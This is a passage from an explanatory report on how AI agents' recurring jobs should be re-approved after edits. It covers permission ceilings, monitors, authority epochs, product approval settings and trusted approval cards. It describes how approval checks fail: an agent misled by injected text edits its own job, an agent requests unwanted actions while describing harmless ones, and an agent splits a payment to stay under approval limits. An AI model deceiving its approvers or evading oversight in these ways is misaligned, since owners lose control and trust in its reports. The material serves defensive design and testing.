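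| Enforcement | Someone weakens the sandbox, the approval rule or the log | Refuse to continue until someone with higher authority makes the change properly |

Zhang and Zhang offer the classes as a checklist of what to examine again. The classes overlap. For example, an incoming email that the agent saves as a rule belongs to both trust context and control state. Most of the nine changes to the Friday job fit one of the classes. Correcting the title fits none, which is a good reason to keep the grant after that change.

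A change of task or phase is easy to overlook because the agent itself can stay the same. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing its work and moves on to publishing it in a shared repository. The model, instructions and tools stay the same, but publishing affects other people and may be hard to undo. The Friday job reaches a similar point when the draft is ready to send.

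### The list of permitted changes and the ceiling

In this model, the grant lists the kinds of change that can occur without cancelling it, which Zhang and Zhang call its transition envelope. It also has a ceiling, which is all the effects it can ever permit. Both stay fixed for the life of the grant, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The agent can start with a smaller permission and receive more later, up to the ceiling.

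The software labels each change and checks whether it is on the list. Any unlisted change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action would be harmless. For example, the owner might allow new versions of one provider's model but not a switch to another provider. A switch would then stop the Friday email even if the new model wrote the same words.

The check covers every change since the user issued the grant. Editing the instructions and then restoring them counts as two changes. If such edits aren't on the list, restoring the original text doesn't bring the grant back. OpenClaw's rule has the same result.

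The ceiling works separately. At any moment *t*, the permission in force is

`P_t = P_prop ∩ B`

Here `B` is the ceiling, `P_prop` is the permission the software proposes for that moment, and `P_t` is the permission the agent gets. The symbol `∩` keeps only the effects that appear in both sets. Suppose the ceiling for the Friday job allows the agent to read the sales data, write a PDF and email the accountant. If the agent decides that customers would like a copy and the software proposes letting it email them too, the agent can still email only the accountant.

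Below the ceiling, the software may always reduce the permission, but it needs the evidence specified in the grant, such as a passed test, to enlarge the permission or replace one effect with another.

Before each action, a monitor outside the agent's control checks that the grant is still alive and that the requested effects are within `P_t`. It also checks any limits on use and delegation, and any condition about the goal or phase of the task. The security argument of Zhang and Zhang is the chain

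`Eff(S_t, a_t) ⊆ Req(a_t) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B`

where `⊆` means "is contained in". `S_t` is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, and `a_t` is the action it takes then. `Req(a_t)` is the set of effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and `Eff(S_t, a_t)` is the set of effects that the action really has. For the Friday email, the real effect must be within the verified request, the request within the current permission, and the permission within the ceiling. If every part of the chain holds, nobody but the accountant can receive the email.

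From this, Zhang and Zhang prove that no series of changes can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. The theorem assumes that:

- every protected effect goes through the monitor
- the verified request includes everything that the action really does
- every permission, including any that the agent passes to a helper, stays within a ceiling that a user issued
- the agent cannot control the monitor.

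A more detailed version in the appendix adds that each action must rely on a single grant. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow grants to justify something neither was meant to allow.

The assumption about verified requests is the hardest to meet in practice. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted test, and the output goes to an outside server. The monitor applies its rules correctly but uses outdated information about the agent, and this can happen any number of times. Preventing it requires notifying the monitor of every relevant change. Even that may not be enough if the monitor underestimates what a change makes possible, so other safeguards, such as controls in the operating system or in front of each tool, have to keep the actual effects within the request.

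Listing permitted changes has a weakness too, because two harmless changes can be harmful together. Adding a software library and editing a configuration file may each be fine, but together they might open a route to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and describe it as the main open problem in their model.

The theorem also doesn't cover whether an action serves the owner's purpose or where information goes. If one grant lets an agent read payroll files and another lets it email the accountant, the agent can send salary data outside the firm without either action exceeding its ceiling.

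#### A good record does not raise the ceiling

After 40 successful Friday runs, the owner might want to give the agent more freedom. Zhang and Zhang allow this below the ceiling but not above it, because the agent can often produce the evidence itself. A record of successful runs suggests that the agent is reliable, but doesn't show that it would resist a malicious instruction in next week's data.

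Starting the agent with a small permission doesn't by itself improve the worst case. If the agent can earn every permission up to a ceiling through its own results, the owner should treat all of them as approved on the first day. A lower security limit needs evidence the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent test. Starting small can still reduce ordinary accidents, especially if the software removes permissions the agent hasn't used for a while.

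Zhang and Zhang report no measurements. They propose replaying tasks with controlled changes and recording how often grants remain valid, later actions go beyond the original effects, harmless changes suspend a grant, and users have to approve again. The model also has no general method for choosing the ceiling, which interrupts useful work if set low and protects very little if set high. A weekly report is one of the easier cases, because the owner can name every intended effect in a sentence.

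### A digest of everything, or of the tool list

A simpler rule would cancel the grant whenever a single digest of the agent's entire state changes, which would detect every recorded change but cancel far too often. If the Friday agent saves a note after each run, the note changes its state, and the grant would be cancelled before the next run. Correcting a title would also cancel it.

Another approach includes only what the agent is able to do. In Zhou (2026), *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, each agent has a certificate that names its model and contains a digest of its tools. This is called capability binding. In simplified notation,

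`H = SHA-256(canonical list of tools)`

and the list gives each tool's identifier, version, code digest and permissions. The agent gets access only if the current `H` equals the one in its certificate. After any change to the tools, a person or organisation has to authorise the agent again. Changes to memories, preferences and conversations don't affect `H`. Zhou leaves them out deliberately, because the tools determine which actions are possible, while the context determines which of them the agent chooses.

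Zhou tested a larger system built around these certificates on five cooperating agents that used real Claude models. It caught all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a tool with altered code and a substituted model. Neither OAuth, a common standard for granting access, nor a standard logging system caught any of them. The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls. Computing the digest for ten tools took about five microseconds.

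The approach is fast and catches the changes it was designed to catch. But the normal runs provide little evidence about routine tool updates, each of which would cancel a certificate. An agent with ten tools, each updated monthly, would need a new authorisation about every three days.

The table compares the two digests, on the assumption that the digest of everything includes the task phase and the sandbox settings.

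| Change | Should it end the grant? | Digest of everything | Digest of tools, plus the model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected title | No | Ends it | Keeps it |
| New instructions | Yes | Ends it | Keeps it |
| Outside text saved as a lasting rule | Yes, or at least a review | Ends it | Keeps it |
| Same tools, but drafting turns into sending | Yes, if the grant was only for drafting | Ends it | Keeps it |
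| New tool | Yes, unless it can't affect the job | Ends it | Ends it |
| Weaker sandbox | Yes | Ends it | Keeps it |

The digest of everything gives the same result in every row, so it can't help the owner tell important changes from trivial ones. The tool list misses several serious changes. If someone changes the Friday instructions from "email the accountant" to "email every customer", the agent still uses `send_email`, so the tool list's digest stays the same. Zhou handles context in other parts of the system, which keep tamper-evident records and check whether the declared model produced an output. Those parts help people investigate a wrong email, but they don't require the owner's approval before it goes out.

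Tools can also change while the tool list stays the same. For a closed-source tool, Zhou's certificate can include only a digest of the tool's public description, such as its name, version and input format. If the supplier changes the service but not the description, the certificate remains valid.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. One way to check is to rerun old inputs and compare the answers, but this works much better for some models than others. Zhou used settings chosen to minimise randomness and ran identical prompts repeatedly on nine models, most of which have since been replaced by newer versions. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against its own earlier answers and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Answers from different providers' models averaged 0.114 when compared with each other, so a poor match from Kimi K2.5 would be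 weak evidence that its provider had changed the model.

### Recalculating the permission after each change

Both digests lead to a yes-or-no answer about the whole grant. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026), the software instead recalculates how much permission is still justified. It can reduce the permission without revoking it and increase it again later, but never above a ceiling that the owner has set.

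The calculation starts from evidence, such as test results. Evidence is valid if it is still sound as a record, and applicable if it fits the current situation. Suppose the firm tested the Friday job in November and changes the model in January. The November results are still valid, but they are not applicable to the new model, so they don't support letting it send emails. The software could reduce the agent's permission from sending to drafting until someone tests it again. Under Zhang and Zhang's approach, an unlisted change of model would suspend the grant completely. Reducing the permission is better for a job that runs at six in the morning, because the user still wakes up to a finished draft.

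The same method covers changes outside the agent. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If prices become much more volatile, those tests no longer apply, and the agent's limits can shrink even though its model, strategy and tools haven't changed.

Shajari also separates changes by what they affect:

- A full disk may stop the Friday report, but it has no bearing on whether the agent has permission to send it.
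- If a manager withdraws approval for this week's email, that email must not go out, but the agent's general permission stays the same.
- If the new model loses the right to send emails, the general permission itself has changed.

A version number called the authority epoch increases only in the last case. Each authorised action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. In Shajari's example, a trading order is waiting in a queue under number 41 when new evidence reduces the agent's limit and the number becomes 42. The software that places orders then rejects the queued order, even though nobody has edited the policy. An optional second number covers changes that affect particular approvals but not the general permission.

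For recurring jobs, an authority epoch improves on a plain revision number. Correcting a job's title doesn't increase the epoch, because the recalculated permission is the same. A weaker sandbox can increase it, even if nobody has edited the job definition. However, if the permission's dependency on the sandbox isn't recorded, the permission survives when it shouldn't. Shajari uses a map of such dependencies and acknowledges that finding missing ones is still a research problem.

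The evidence for the design is limited to scripted tests of a prototype with a simulated stockbroker. The prototype rejected orders with an outdated authority epoch, but it doesn't include the second number. Shajari claims no results beyond trading. A small firm would also need a lot of machinery to protect one weekly email.

The OpenClaw app for macOS already uses a simple form of the idea. Before running a command, it checks the command against the current policy. If someone has edited the policy since the approval, the command still runs as long as the current policy allows it. The check doesn't require the policy's digest to be unchanged, so an unrelated edit can't block an approved command.

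### How payments, code reviews and browser extensions handle changes

The EU payment rules described earlier require full authentication again when a customer amends a series of recurring payments. India's 2019 rules for recurring card payments similarly required an additional check for the first payment and whenever a customer registered, changed or cancelled a mandate. These rules are easy to apply because a recurring payment has only a few important terms. An agent's instructions, however, can run to several pages, and a change to any sentence might matter.

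GitHub's code review is a closer equivalent to the edited script. A project can require reviewers to approve a proposed change before it becomes part of the main code, and can choose a setting that dismisses those approvals when someone adds new code to the proposal. A reviewer who approved version 7 then has to look again at version 8, even if the only difference is a corrected comment. Teams that find this too strict can leave the setting off, but then an approval can remain in place for code the reviewer never read.

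Browser extensions are more like the tool list. When an update to a Chrome extension adds permissions that need a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. An update that adds no permissions installs without a prompt, even if the developer has rewritten all the code. This spares users a prompt for every bug fix, but it also means that an extension with permission to read every website can start doing something quite different with what it reads.

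The Friday job needs a mixture of these rules. The recipient, account and frequency resemble the terms of a recurring payment, so changing any of them should require a new approval. The script and instructions resemble reviewed code, so the safe rule is to cancel the approval after any edit. For tools and credentials, the extension rule is a reasonable minimum, since it lets a routine update keep the grant if it adds no new access. That rule isn't enough for a tool that sends money or deletes data, because a change to the tool's code could cause serious harm using the access the agent already has.

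## Who should re-approve a changed job, and what happens if nobody answers?

After an edit cancels the Friday job's approval, someone has to decide whether the new version may run. In a small firm this is the owner, who may well have made the edit. Larger firms can give different people permission to edit the job, to approve it, and to change the approval rules. Permission to change the rules is the most powerful, because a person who can switch off approval for email can let the job send email without anyone approving it.

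### Agents that edit their own jobs

Suppose the agent mistakes a comment in the sales database for an instruction and adds a recipient to the job. If the agent can answer the approval request, it will probably say yes for the same reason it made the edit. An agent can usefully propose changes to its own job, but someone who wasn't misled by the same text has to approve them.

Products restrict such edits to different degrees. In Squirro, a user can ask the agent to set up a scheduled task during a chat, but a scheduled run can't create or reschedule one. Anthropic lets a Claude Code desktop task change its own instructions or schedule through a tool, and tells the user to start the task by hand and approve the call each time. The instructions are also stored in an ordinary file on the computer, and edits to it take effect at the next run. Anthropic mentions no separate approval for these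 edits, so it would be sensible to block the agent from writing to the file. Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, has a tool for creating, editing and removing jobs.

Hermes places tighter limits on loosening the approval rules. Nous Research's *Security* describes a command that searches past approvals and suggests rules that would avoid similar prompts. The command adds a rule only if the user selects it, and never suggests one for recursive deletion or other destructive commands, however often the user has approved them.

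### When to require a second person

OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines separate permissions for ordinary changes, approval decisions and administration. The administrator's permission includes all the others, so one administrator can edit the Friday job, approve the new version and change the rules. OpenClaw describes these permissions as a guardrail among people who already trust each other, and recommends separate installations for anyone who needs stronger separation.

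Such permissions help only if the software checks them everywhere. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a missing check in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2 that let users without the approval permission decide approval requests. GitLab's *GHSA-49cg-279w-m73x* (2026) lists another OpenClaw flaw, in which an empty list of approvers could count as authorisation when it should mean that nobody can approve.

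OpenAI's shared agents for businesses have an owner and can have several editors. *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says editors can change the shared draft and publish new versions, but only the owner can appoint other editors or delete the agent. Actions that change outside data require approval by default, though some apps allow the setting "Never ask". OpenAI doesn't list this setting among the owner's exclusive powers, so an editor may be able to rewrite the instructions, publish them and turn off the approval prompts. Administrators can restrict apps and actions for everyone. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) advises administrators to define review, approval and rollback processes before a wide launch.

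Nautobot, a system for managing computer networks, is stricter. If a scheduled job needs approval, another user must approve it, according to Nautobot's *Job Scheduling and Approvals*.

Requiring a second person's approval would be excessive for a new sentence in the Friday email. It is worth the delay when the editor could profit from the change, such as a new bank account for supplier payments, or when nobody can undo the result. The UT Austin slides make a similar distinction. One person approves an exact email or software release, while deleting data or replacing a master key requires two people or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks, extra logging and a later review.

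The delay can be long. The table shows how many of 100 requests would miss the deadline if each manager answered in time nine times out of ten, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Late requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One named manager | 10 |
| Both of two managers | 19 |
| Either of two managers | 1 |
| Any two of three managers | About 3 |

Requiring a second signature makes delays more common, but naming a deputy reduces them, so a firm that wants two signatures should probably name three people.

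### What to put in a re-approval request

After an edit, the approver mainly needs to know what will happen differently. The request for the Friday job could look like this:

```text
FRIDAY REPORT: changed since your last approval

New effects
  Recipients before:  accountant@books.example
  Recipients now:     accountant@books.example
                      assistant@books.example (new, outside the firm)

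Instructions
  Before:  Report total sales for the week.
  Now:     Report total sales for the week and list sales by customer.

Unchanged (select to view)
  Script, sending account, schedule, model, sandbox

Last approval
  2 October 2026, revision 12
  One email a week to one recipient; 8 later runs

This edit
  By a colleague, 3 December 2026, 22:10, revision 14
  Next run: 4 December, 06:00
  If nobody approves: revision 14 will not run
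```

The comparison has to start from the last approved version, not the last saved one. If revision 13 added the assistant and revision 14 corrected a typo, comparing 13 with 14 would show only the typo. The date and scope of the last approval help remind the owner what they agreed to, which they may have forgotten after two months.

Software can identify the new recipient by comparing two lists, but it can't reliably detect that "list sales by customer" sends customers' names to an outside firm. The request should therefore show the old and new instructions in full. A model could add a summary, clearly marked as possibly wrong.

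OpenClaw can already display some effects this way. The component that asks for approval can attach a summary such as "Send to 3 recipients via email (external)". OpenClaw displays the facts the component supplies and never infers them from the message's wording. It doesn't combine the summary with a comparison of the old and new job.

The layout above is a design proposal, and the closest evidence for putting the new effects first comes from code review. *First Come First Served* (2022) examined 219,476 proposed code changes in 138 Java projects on GitHub, where files appear in alphabetical order. It found that earlier files received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of added lines. In an experiment with 106 people, the odds of finding one type of fault were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but position made no difference for the other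 type.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that comments show how active reviewers are, not how well they review. The experiment is better evidence because it measured whether people found the faults, although its results may not carry over to approval requests, which are much shorter than code changes. The order of the fields in a request still seems worth getting right. If the software printed the canonical record of the Friday email, with its field names sorted alphabetically, the recipient field, `to`, would come second to last.

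People who write simple if-this-then-that rules, such as those for home lights and heating, can also struggle to see how an edit changes what the rules do. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents displays for comparing such rules. An agent's instructions are harder to compare because a paragraph of ordinary language has no fixed list of triggers and actions.

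If a changed condition stops a run halfway, the UT Austin slides recommend that the request also include the reason for the stop, the state the software found, and a new operation it has prepared but not carried out. The approver can then decide without searching the logs.

### Denying, waiting and asking again

The UT Austin slides also warn builders never to treat an approver's absence as permission. Most defaults follow this rule, but owners can often change them. By default, Nous Research's Hermes blocks commands in scheduled jobs if they match a list of dangerous patterns, and the agent has to find another way. If the owner changes one setting from `deny` to `approve`, Hermes approves these commands automatically, except for a few so destructive that it always refuses them.

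As of May 2026, scheduled jobs in OpenAI's Codex normally never requested approval, so there was usually no request for anyone to answer. Operations outside the sandbox failed. Administrators could forbid the never-ask setting, in which case a job used the approval behaviour of its selected mode.

Zapier, which connects business apps, has an experimental feature for programs that run unattended. A call that needs approval fails and returns a link that the program can pass to a person. According to Zapier's *Permissions*, approving the request creates a rule, typically for reading only or for both reading and writing, so a late answer can permit more than the call that failed. After approval, the program has to try the call again.

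| System | If nobody answers | What a late approval does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw scheduled command | Denies it at once if no approval app is connected; otherwise waits until the request expires | Cannot restart a closed run |
| Claude Code desktop task, by Anthropic | The run waits | Lets the same run continue |
| Squirro task set to "defer" | The run waits | Continues from where the run stopped |
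| Hermes scheduled job, by Nous Research | Blocks the flagged command | No request is left to approve |
| Unattended program using Zapier | The call fails and returns a link | Creates a rule; the program must retry |
| Nautobot scheduled job | The job stays in the approval queue | Lets the job run, after an extra confirmation if its date has passed |

A denial ends the uncertainty quickly, but someone has to notice it. OpenClaw puts an explanation in the run's error message, which helps only if someone reads it before the accountant asks for the missing report.

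Sometimes the approver has left the firm. Nautobot runs each job with its owner's access and disables the schedule if an administrator has removed that owner's account. Another user with permission to change and run the job can take it over, which turns the schedule back on. If the job was still waiting for approval, Nautobot keeps any approvals already given. For an agent's job, it would be safer to restart the approval process, since the new owner's accounts may give the agent access to different data.

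### Squirro's approval rules

Squirro lets a firm choose a different response for each tool. A rule matches tool names against a pattern and gives one of five answers. From least to most strict, they are:

1. `approve`: run the call without asking.
2. `interactive`: ask the person in the conversation.
3. `defer`: pause until someone approves.
4. `reject`: refuse the call and tell the agent.
5. `hide`: remove the tool, so the agent never tries to use it.

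The first four affect only tools that their makers have marked as needing approval. If someone forgets to mark the email tool, a rule to reject emails does nothing, though `hide` still works.

When several rules match, the last one applies. An administrator can therefore reject every tool and then add an exception for `send_email`. If the exception came first, the general rule would override it.

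Squirro has two sets of rules, one for the whole project and one for each scheduled task. When both cover the same tool, Squirro applies the stricter rule, so a task can tighten the project's rules but not loosen them. A task's rules also can't grant `approve`, because Squirro changes `approve` or `interactive` in those rules to `defer`.

| Project's rule for a tool | Task's rule | What happens in a scheduled run |
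|---|---|---|
| `approve` | None | The call runs |
| `approve` | `defer` | The run waits |
| `approve` | `approve` | The run waits |
| `reject` | `approve` | Squirro refuses the call |
| None | `approve` | The run waits |
| None | None | Squirro refuses the call |

The third row follows from the documented rules but may surprise people, because adding `approve` to a task makes it stricter than leaving the rule out.

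This is a good way to separate editing a task from loosening the rules. A colleague who can edit the Friday task can make its emails wait for approval, but only someone who can change the project's policy can let them go out without it. This doesn't work if the firm gives both permissions to the same people.

### A Friday job edited on Thursday night

On Thursday at 22:10, a colleague adds the accountant's assistant to the Friday email and asks for sales by customer. The run is due at six the next morning, and the owner is travelling until Monday. The firm can skip the run, delay it or run the old version.

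Skipping the run prevents customer names from leaving the firm without approval, but the accountant gets no report. The next scheduled run covers only week 50, so someone has to run the week 49 report by hand. Skipping causes less trouble for the job that deletes reports older than 90 days, because its next run can delete whatever the skipped run left behind.

Waiting saves the work, but the result depends on where the job stops. If the job prepares the PDF on Friday and waits before sending the email, the owner can check the actual report on Monday, although it won't include corrections made over the weekend. If the whole job waits and the script works out the week from the date, a Monday approval produces a report for week 50 with only one day of sales. Even with the week fixed at 49, the report arrives three days late.

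A late request should therefore show when the run was due and how old its data is. Nautobot's extra confirmation is sensible, since an owner clearing a queue on Monday morning may not notice that a job was meant for Friday. Hermes is stricter in live sessions, where by default a prompt expires after five minutes and can't be reopened. The user then has to ask for the operation again and approve a new request. Nous Research doesn't count the expiry as a denial.

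Frequent jobs also need a limit on how much work can pile up. An hourly summary job would come due about 80 times before Monday morning, and the old summaries would be of little use. For runs missed while the computer was asleep, Anthropic starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and drops the rest. The software could handle approval requests similarly by keeping only the newest. Anthropic also suggests writing time limits into the instructions, such as skipping a review after 5 p.m., but a deadline enforced by the software doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

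Running the old version sends the accountant the usual report on time, without the customer list or the extra recipient. This is safe only if the software saves the colleague's edit as a draft and keeps the approved version in force until someone approves the new one. Restoring the old text after the edit has taken effect is different, because the edit has ended the grant. OpenAI keeps drafts separate from published versions in its shared business agents, though editors can publish without a second person's approval.

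The main risk is that the colleague may have edited the job because the old version was wrong. If the firm changed accountants on Thursday, running the old version would send the firm's sales figures to the former accountant. Anyone who can edit the job should therefore be able to stop the old version immediately and without approval, because stopping a job only reduces what the agent can do. The software should also skip the run if the colleague has changed `report.py`.

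Running the old version seems best for this edit, because it leaves out only two additions that can wait until Monday. Skipping the run is better if an edit corrects a mistake or removes a recipient. In both cases, the software can prepare the new email for the owner to review and, in the meantime, send the approval request to a deputy.

The old version also needs a time limit, or it could keep running for months while the draft sits unread. Anthropic has a comparable limit for cloud tasks that lose their connection to GitHub. The task skips its runs for up to 72 hours, and Anthropic turns it off if nobody has reconnected it by then. A weekly job would need a longer limit, perhaps two runs.

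## How much protection is left when the approver sees only part of the action?

Suppose the owner approves a Friday card that reads "Send weekly report to accountant" but doesn't show that an outside address will get a blind copy. The descriptor lists both addresses, so its digest covers both, and the enforcement point sends the email to both.

All the checks have worked, yet the owner never agreed to the second recipient. Binding guarantees that the recorded operation is the one that runs, but not that the approver understood it or even saw all of it.

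The approval still protects the owner from changes made after the decision, such as an added recipient or a different attachment. If the operation was already wrong when the approval card went out, the approval helps only if the card shows what is wrong.

### What a card can leave out

| What the card does | Example from the Friday job | What the owner could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens long text | Shows the first two lines of the email | A sentence further down with new bank details |
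| Hides fields | Shows the main recipient and the subject | The blind copy |
| Uses the agent's own description | "Sending the weekly report to the accountant" | Anything the agent left out or got wrong |
| Hides private data | Masks a bank account number | That it is the wrong account |
| Shows one step of a longer plan | "Copy `customers.csv` to `/srv/reports`" | That the next step emails everything in that folder |

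Shortened text is the easiest problem to fix, as long as the card clearly shows that text is missing and lets the owner open the rest. A hidden field is worse because the owner has no reason to look for it. The agent's own description is the least reliable, since a mistake or malicious instruction that affects the action can also affect the description.

Hiding private data can be the right choice. An approval card on a locked phone shouldn't show customers' sales figures to whoever picks it up. Passwords rarely need to appear, because the owner can't judge a password by sight and learns more from the name of the account it opens. But the owner may need to see a bank account number to decide. If the approver isn't allowed to see the number, the firm can send the request to somebody who is, or have trusted software compare it with the last approved number and show only whether it has changed.

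An approval card that shows only one step can mislead even if it describes that step accurately. For example, copying a customer list into a folder looks harmless until the owner learns that the agent will then email the folder's contents. The software can reliably list earlier steps from its log, but later steps exist only in the agent's plan, which the agent may change.

Kodathala and colleagues measured a simple version of this problem in a scripted test where an agent tried to pay out $500 in ten payments of $50, each small enough not to need an approval card. The agent succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one. Nobody has an equally simple total to limit for emails and files.

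### OpenClaw's shortened previews

OpenClaw shortens long commands on its cards and in its list of standing grants, but it checks later runs against the full text, so a different command can't pass as the approved one. The shortening can still lead the owner to approve a command without having read the end of it.

The owner can see the rest in several places. The command `openclaw approvals pending` prints a table of shortened requests, always followed by a "Full request text" block that contains each one in full. On a Mac, the approval panel shows the whole command in scrollable text, with the working folder underneath and the program's path under "Details". Pressing Return alone doesn't approve anything, which should prevent some accidental approvals when a panel appears while the owner is typing.

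OpenClaw's description of the Mac panel doesn't mention the environment settings, although a standing grant covers them. In the Friday job, one of these settings is the mail server's address. An owner who relied on the panel could approve the right command with the wrong server.

Summaries of recipients have a similar gap. In an example from OpenClaw, the card for an email to three outside recipients gives two addresses and then "+1 more". A summary like this would expose the blind copy in the Friday email, because the owner expects one recipient and would see a count of two. It wouldn't reveal that someone had replaced one of a newsletter's 40 subscribers, since the count would still be 40. If the component that supplies the count leaves out blind copies, the summary will too.

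### Building the card from the descriptor

Online banking has a rule called "what you see is what you sign": a person must see exactly what their signature will cover. The rule fails when someone who gains from a mismatch controls the display. With AI agents, the untrusted party is the agent, which often writes the text in the chat or terminal where the user has to answer.

A trusted card avoids this because software outside the agent's control builds it from the descriptor. In ASU, by Kodathala and colleagues, the software turns each field into a line on the card and sends the page straight to the user's phone, so the agent can't edit the card.

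For the Friday email, a trusted card might look like this:

```text
SEND EMAIL to 2 recipients
  accountant@books.example
  archive@mail.example      (blind copy, first time)

From:        reports@firm.example
Subject:     "Weekly report, week 49"
Body:        "The report for week 49 is attached."
Attachment:  week-49.pdf (open)
Job:         friday-report

Written by the agent, may be false:
  "Sending the weekly report to the accountant."
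```

The original card showed the owner only the agent's sentence. This card puts two addresses above that sentence, so the owner can notice that it mentions only one of them.

Printing every field isn't quite enough, because a field can contain text that is hard to read or looks like part of the card. ASU has these rules:

- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, whichever argument it came from. The software also checks whether each one is new.
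- Values appear in quotation marks with their type, so the word "true" looks different from a setting that is switched on.
- Invisible characters appear as visible codes, and a long run of blanks appears as a count.
- The card cuts very long values, but adds a warning and a button that shows the rest.
- Names that the agent chose for its arguments appear in a separate part of the card, so that they can't pass for the system's own labels.
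- A command with a program written directly into it gets a warning.
- The agent's explanation starts out folded away and carries a label saying that it is untrusted.

Different operations are meant to always produce different cards. The team checked this with automated tests of the code, which is good evidence but not a proof.

Most agent runtimes leave the display of approval requests to the developer. Kodathala and colleagues found that only OpenClaw, of the ten they audited, came with an approval card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. They also tested form prompts in the Python software for MCP, which passes the tool server's message to the user's program unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The MCP specification already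 calls for a different method, based on a web address, for sensitive requests.

The sample card for the payment protocol AP2 has a smaller fault. The signed mandate uses a fixed identifier for the merchant, but the card shows a name the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the same. The team attributes this to the sample card, not the mandate.

Even a perfect card shows only what is in the request. If the request is `python3 report.py --week 49`, the owner can read the whole command and still learn very little about what the script will do. This is another reason to require approval for the finished email rather than the command.

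### Tests with false descriptions

Kodathala and colleagues simulated all the people in the experiments they published in October 2026. The approvers were either short programs with fixed rules or language models, so the results don't show how often real people would make these mistakes.

The largest test used 609 pairs built from AgentDojo tasks. Each pair combined an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with an unwanted action that an attacker wants the agent to take. The team replayed the correct steps of the ordinary task and inserted the unwanted action just before the last important step. The agent then requested the unwanted action but described the step the user was expecting. To determine whether the unwanted action had succeeded, the team checked a log of what had happened rather than the agent's report.

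The table shows how often it did, for two kinds of simulated approver.

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Payee and amount only | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares everything on the card with the task | 54% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 18% | 54% | 5% |

The approver in the top row is better than any real person, and the team treats its results as the best case. With the trusted card, it approved no unwanted actions. The remaining 3% came from actions that the rules allowed without a card, such as opening a web page. Because the 609 pairs use only 26 different unwanted actions, the 54% is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 42% to 65%.

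The bottom row seems more worrying. If the approver believes the agent, a complete card gives no benefit if it includes the agent's explanation. A card with just the payee and the amount did better because it had no text from the agent. Showing the full operation without the explanation worked best. For a recurring job, leaving out the explanation loses little, since the owner already knows what the Friday email is for.

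In a separate comparison, the agent described its actions honestly, and the approver was a program that reads the main fields but overlooks some differences. Unwanted actions succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and the amount, and 6% of the time with the full card. The software bound every argument in both versions, so the difference came from the display alone. The payee and the amount cover most of what matters in a payment, but not in an email.

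These percentages depend on how the team programmed its simulated approvers to behave. But when only the agent's false description was shown, the same 54% got through with both approvers in the table. If the screen shows only a description of a harmless email, even a very careful approver has no reason to object.

### Tests with language models as approvers

Some products already let a model decide whether an agent's action may run, so Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 34 requests to judge. Twenty-three were harmful, and 11 were harmless but looked slightly unusual. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the trusted card alone. The test was repeated several times, producing 6,120 decisions, and cost $8.48 in total.

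The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted card. The increase was large for every model, but the models differed in how many harmless requests they refused. Four of the 15 models show the range.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, from the agent's description | Harmful requests refused, from the trusted card | Harmless requests refused, from the trusted card |
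|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |

One request was almost the same as the Friday email. The user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent had added a blind copy to an outside address. At the most predictable setting, all 15 models approved the request when shown the description but refused it when shown the card. One model's stated reason for approving was that the action matched the user's request exactly, which was true of the description it had seen.

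The models caught every hidden recipient, false description and piece of hidden text when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the agent's description. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses from the description alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it. Some harmful requests had exactly the same description as harmless ones, so even a smarter approver couldn't tell them apart without seeing more than the description.

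The weakest result on the card was 88%, for requests with a plausible but wrong value, such as an account number with two digits swapped. Some models accepted the wrong value even though it was visible. A trusted card can't show which account the user meant unless the software has something to compare the account number with.

#### Why the models refused harmless requests

Across all the models, 16% of the harmless requests were refused with the trusted card and none with the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text, which the team had put in the body of many messages to avoid using real content. The card showed the placeholder, and the models objected that the agent was sending a dummy instead of the report. They gave this as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would be about 2%.

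The placeholder could also have inflated the models' 98% catch rate for harmful requests, but not by much. If every refusal that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss, the rate would still be 92%.

This problem could easily come up if the software builds the body of the Friday email from a template and fills in the week number only when sending. The card would show something like "The report for week {N} is attached", and a careful approver might reasonably refuse it. The software should fill in the template before requesting approval.

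Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so the models didn't seem to rely on it, unlike the credulous approver in the AgentDojo test. That is reassuring for firms that use a model as the approver, but the result doesn't show how much a tired owner would rely on the explanation.

### What the proofs do and don't guarantee

Kodathala and colleagues also used the proof program Tamarin to examine cards written by the agent. Even with such a card, the operation that runs is guaranteed to be the one whose digest the approver's phone signed, and to run only once. An outsider with the approver's public key can also check the signature. But there is no longer a guarantee that the approver agreed to that operation.

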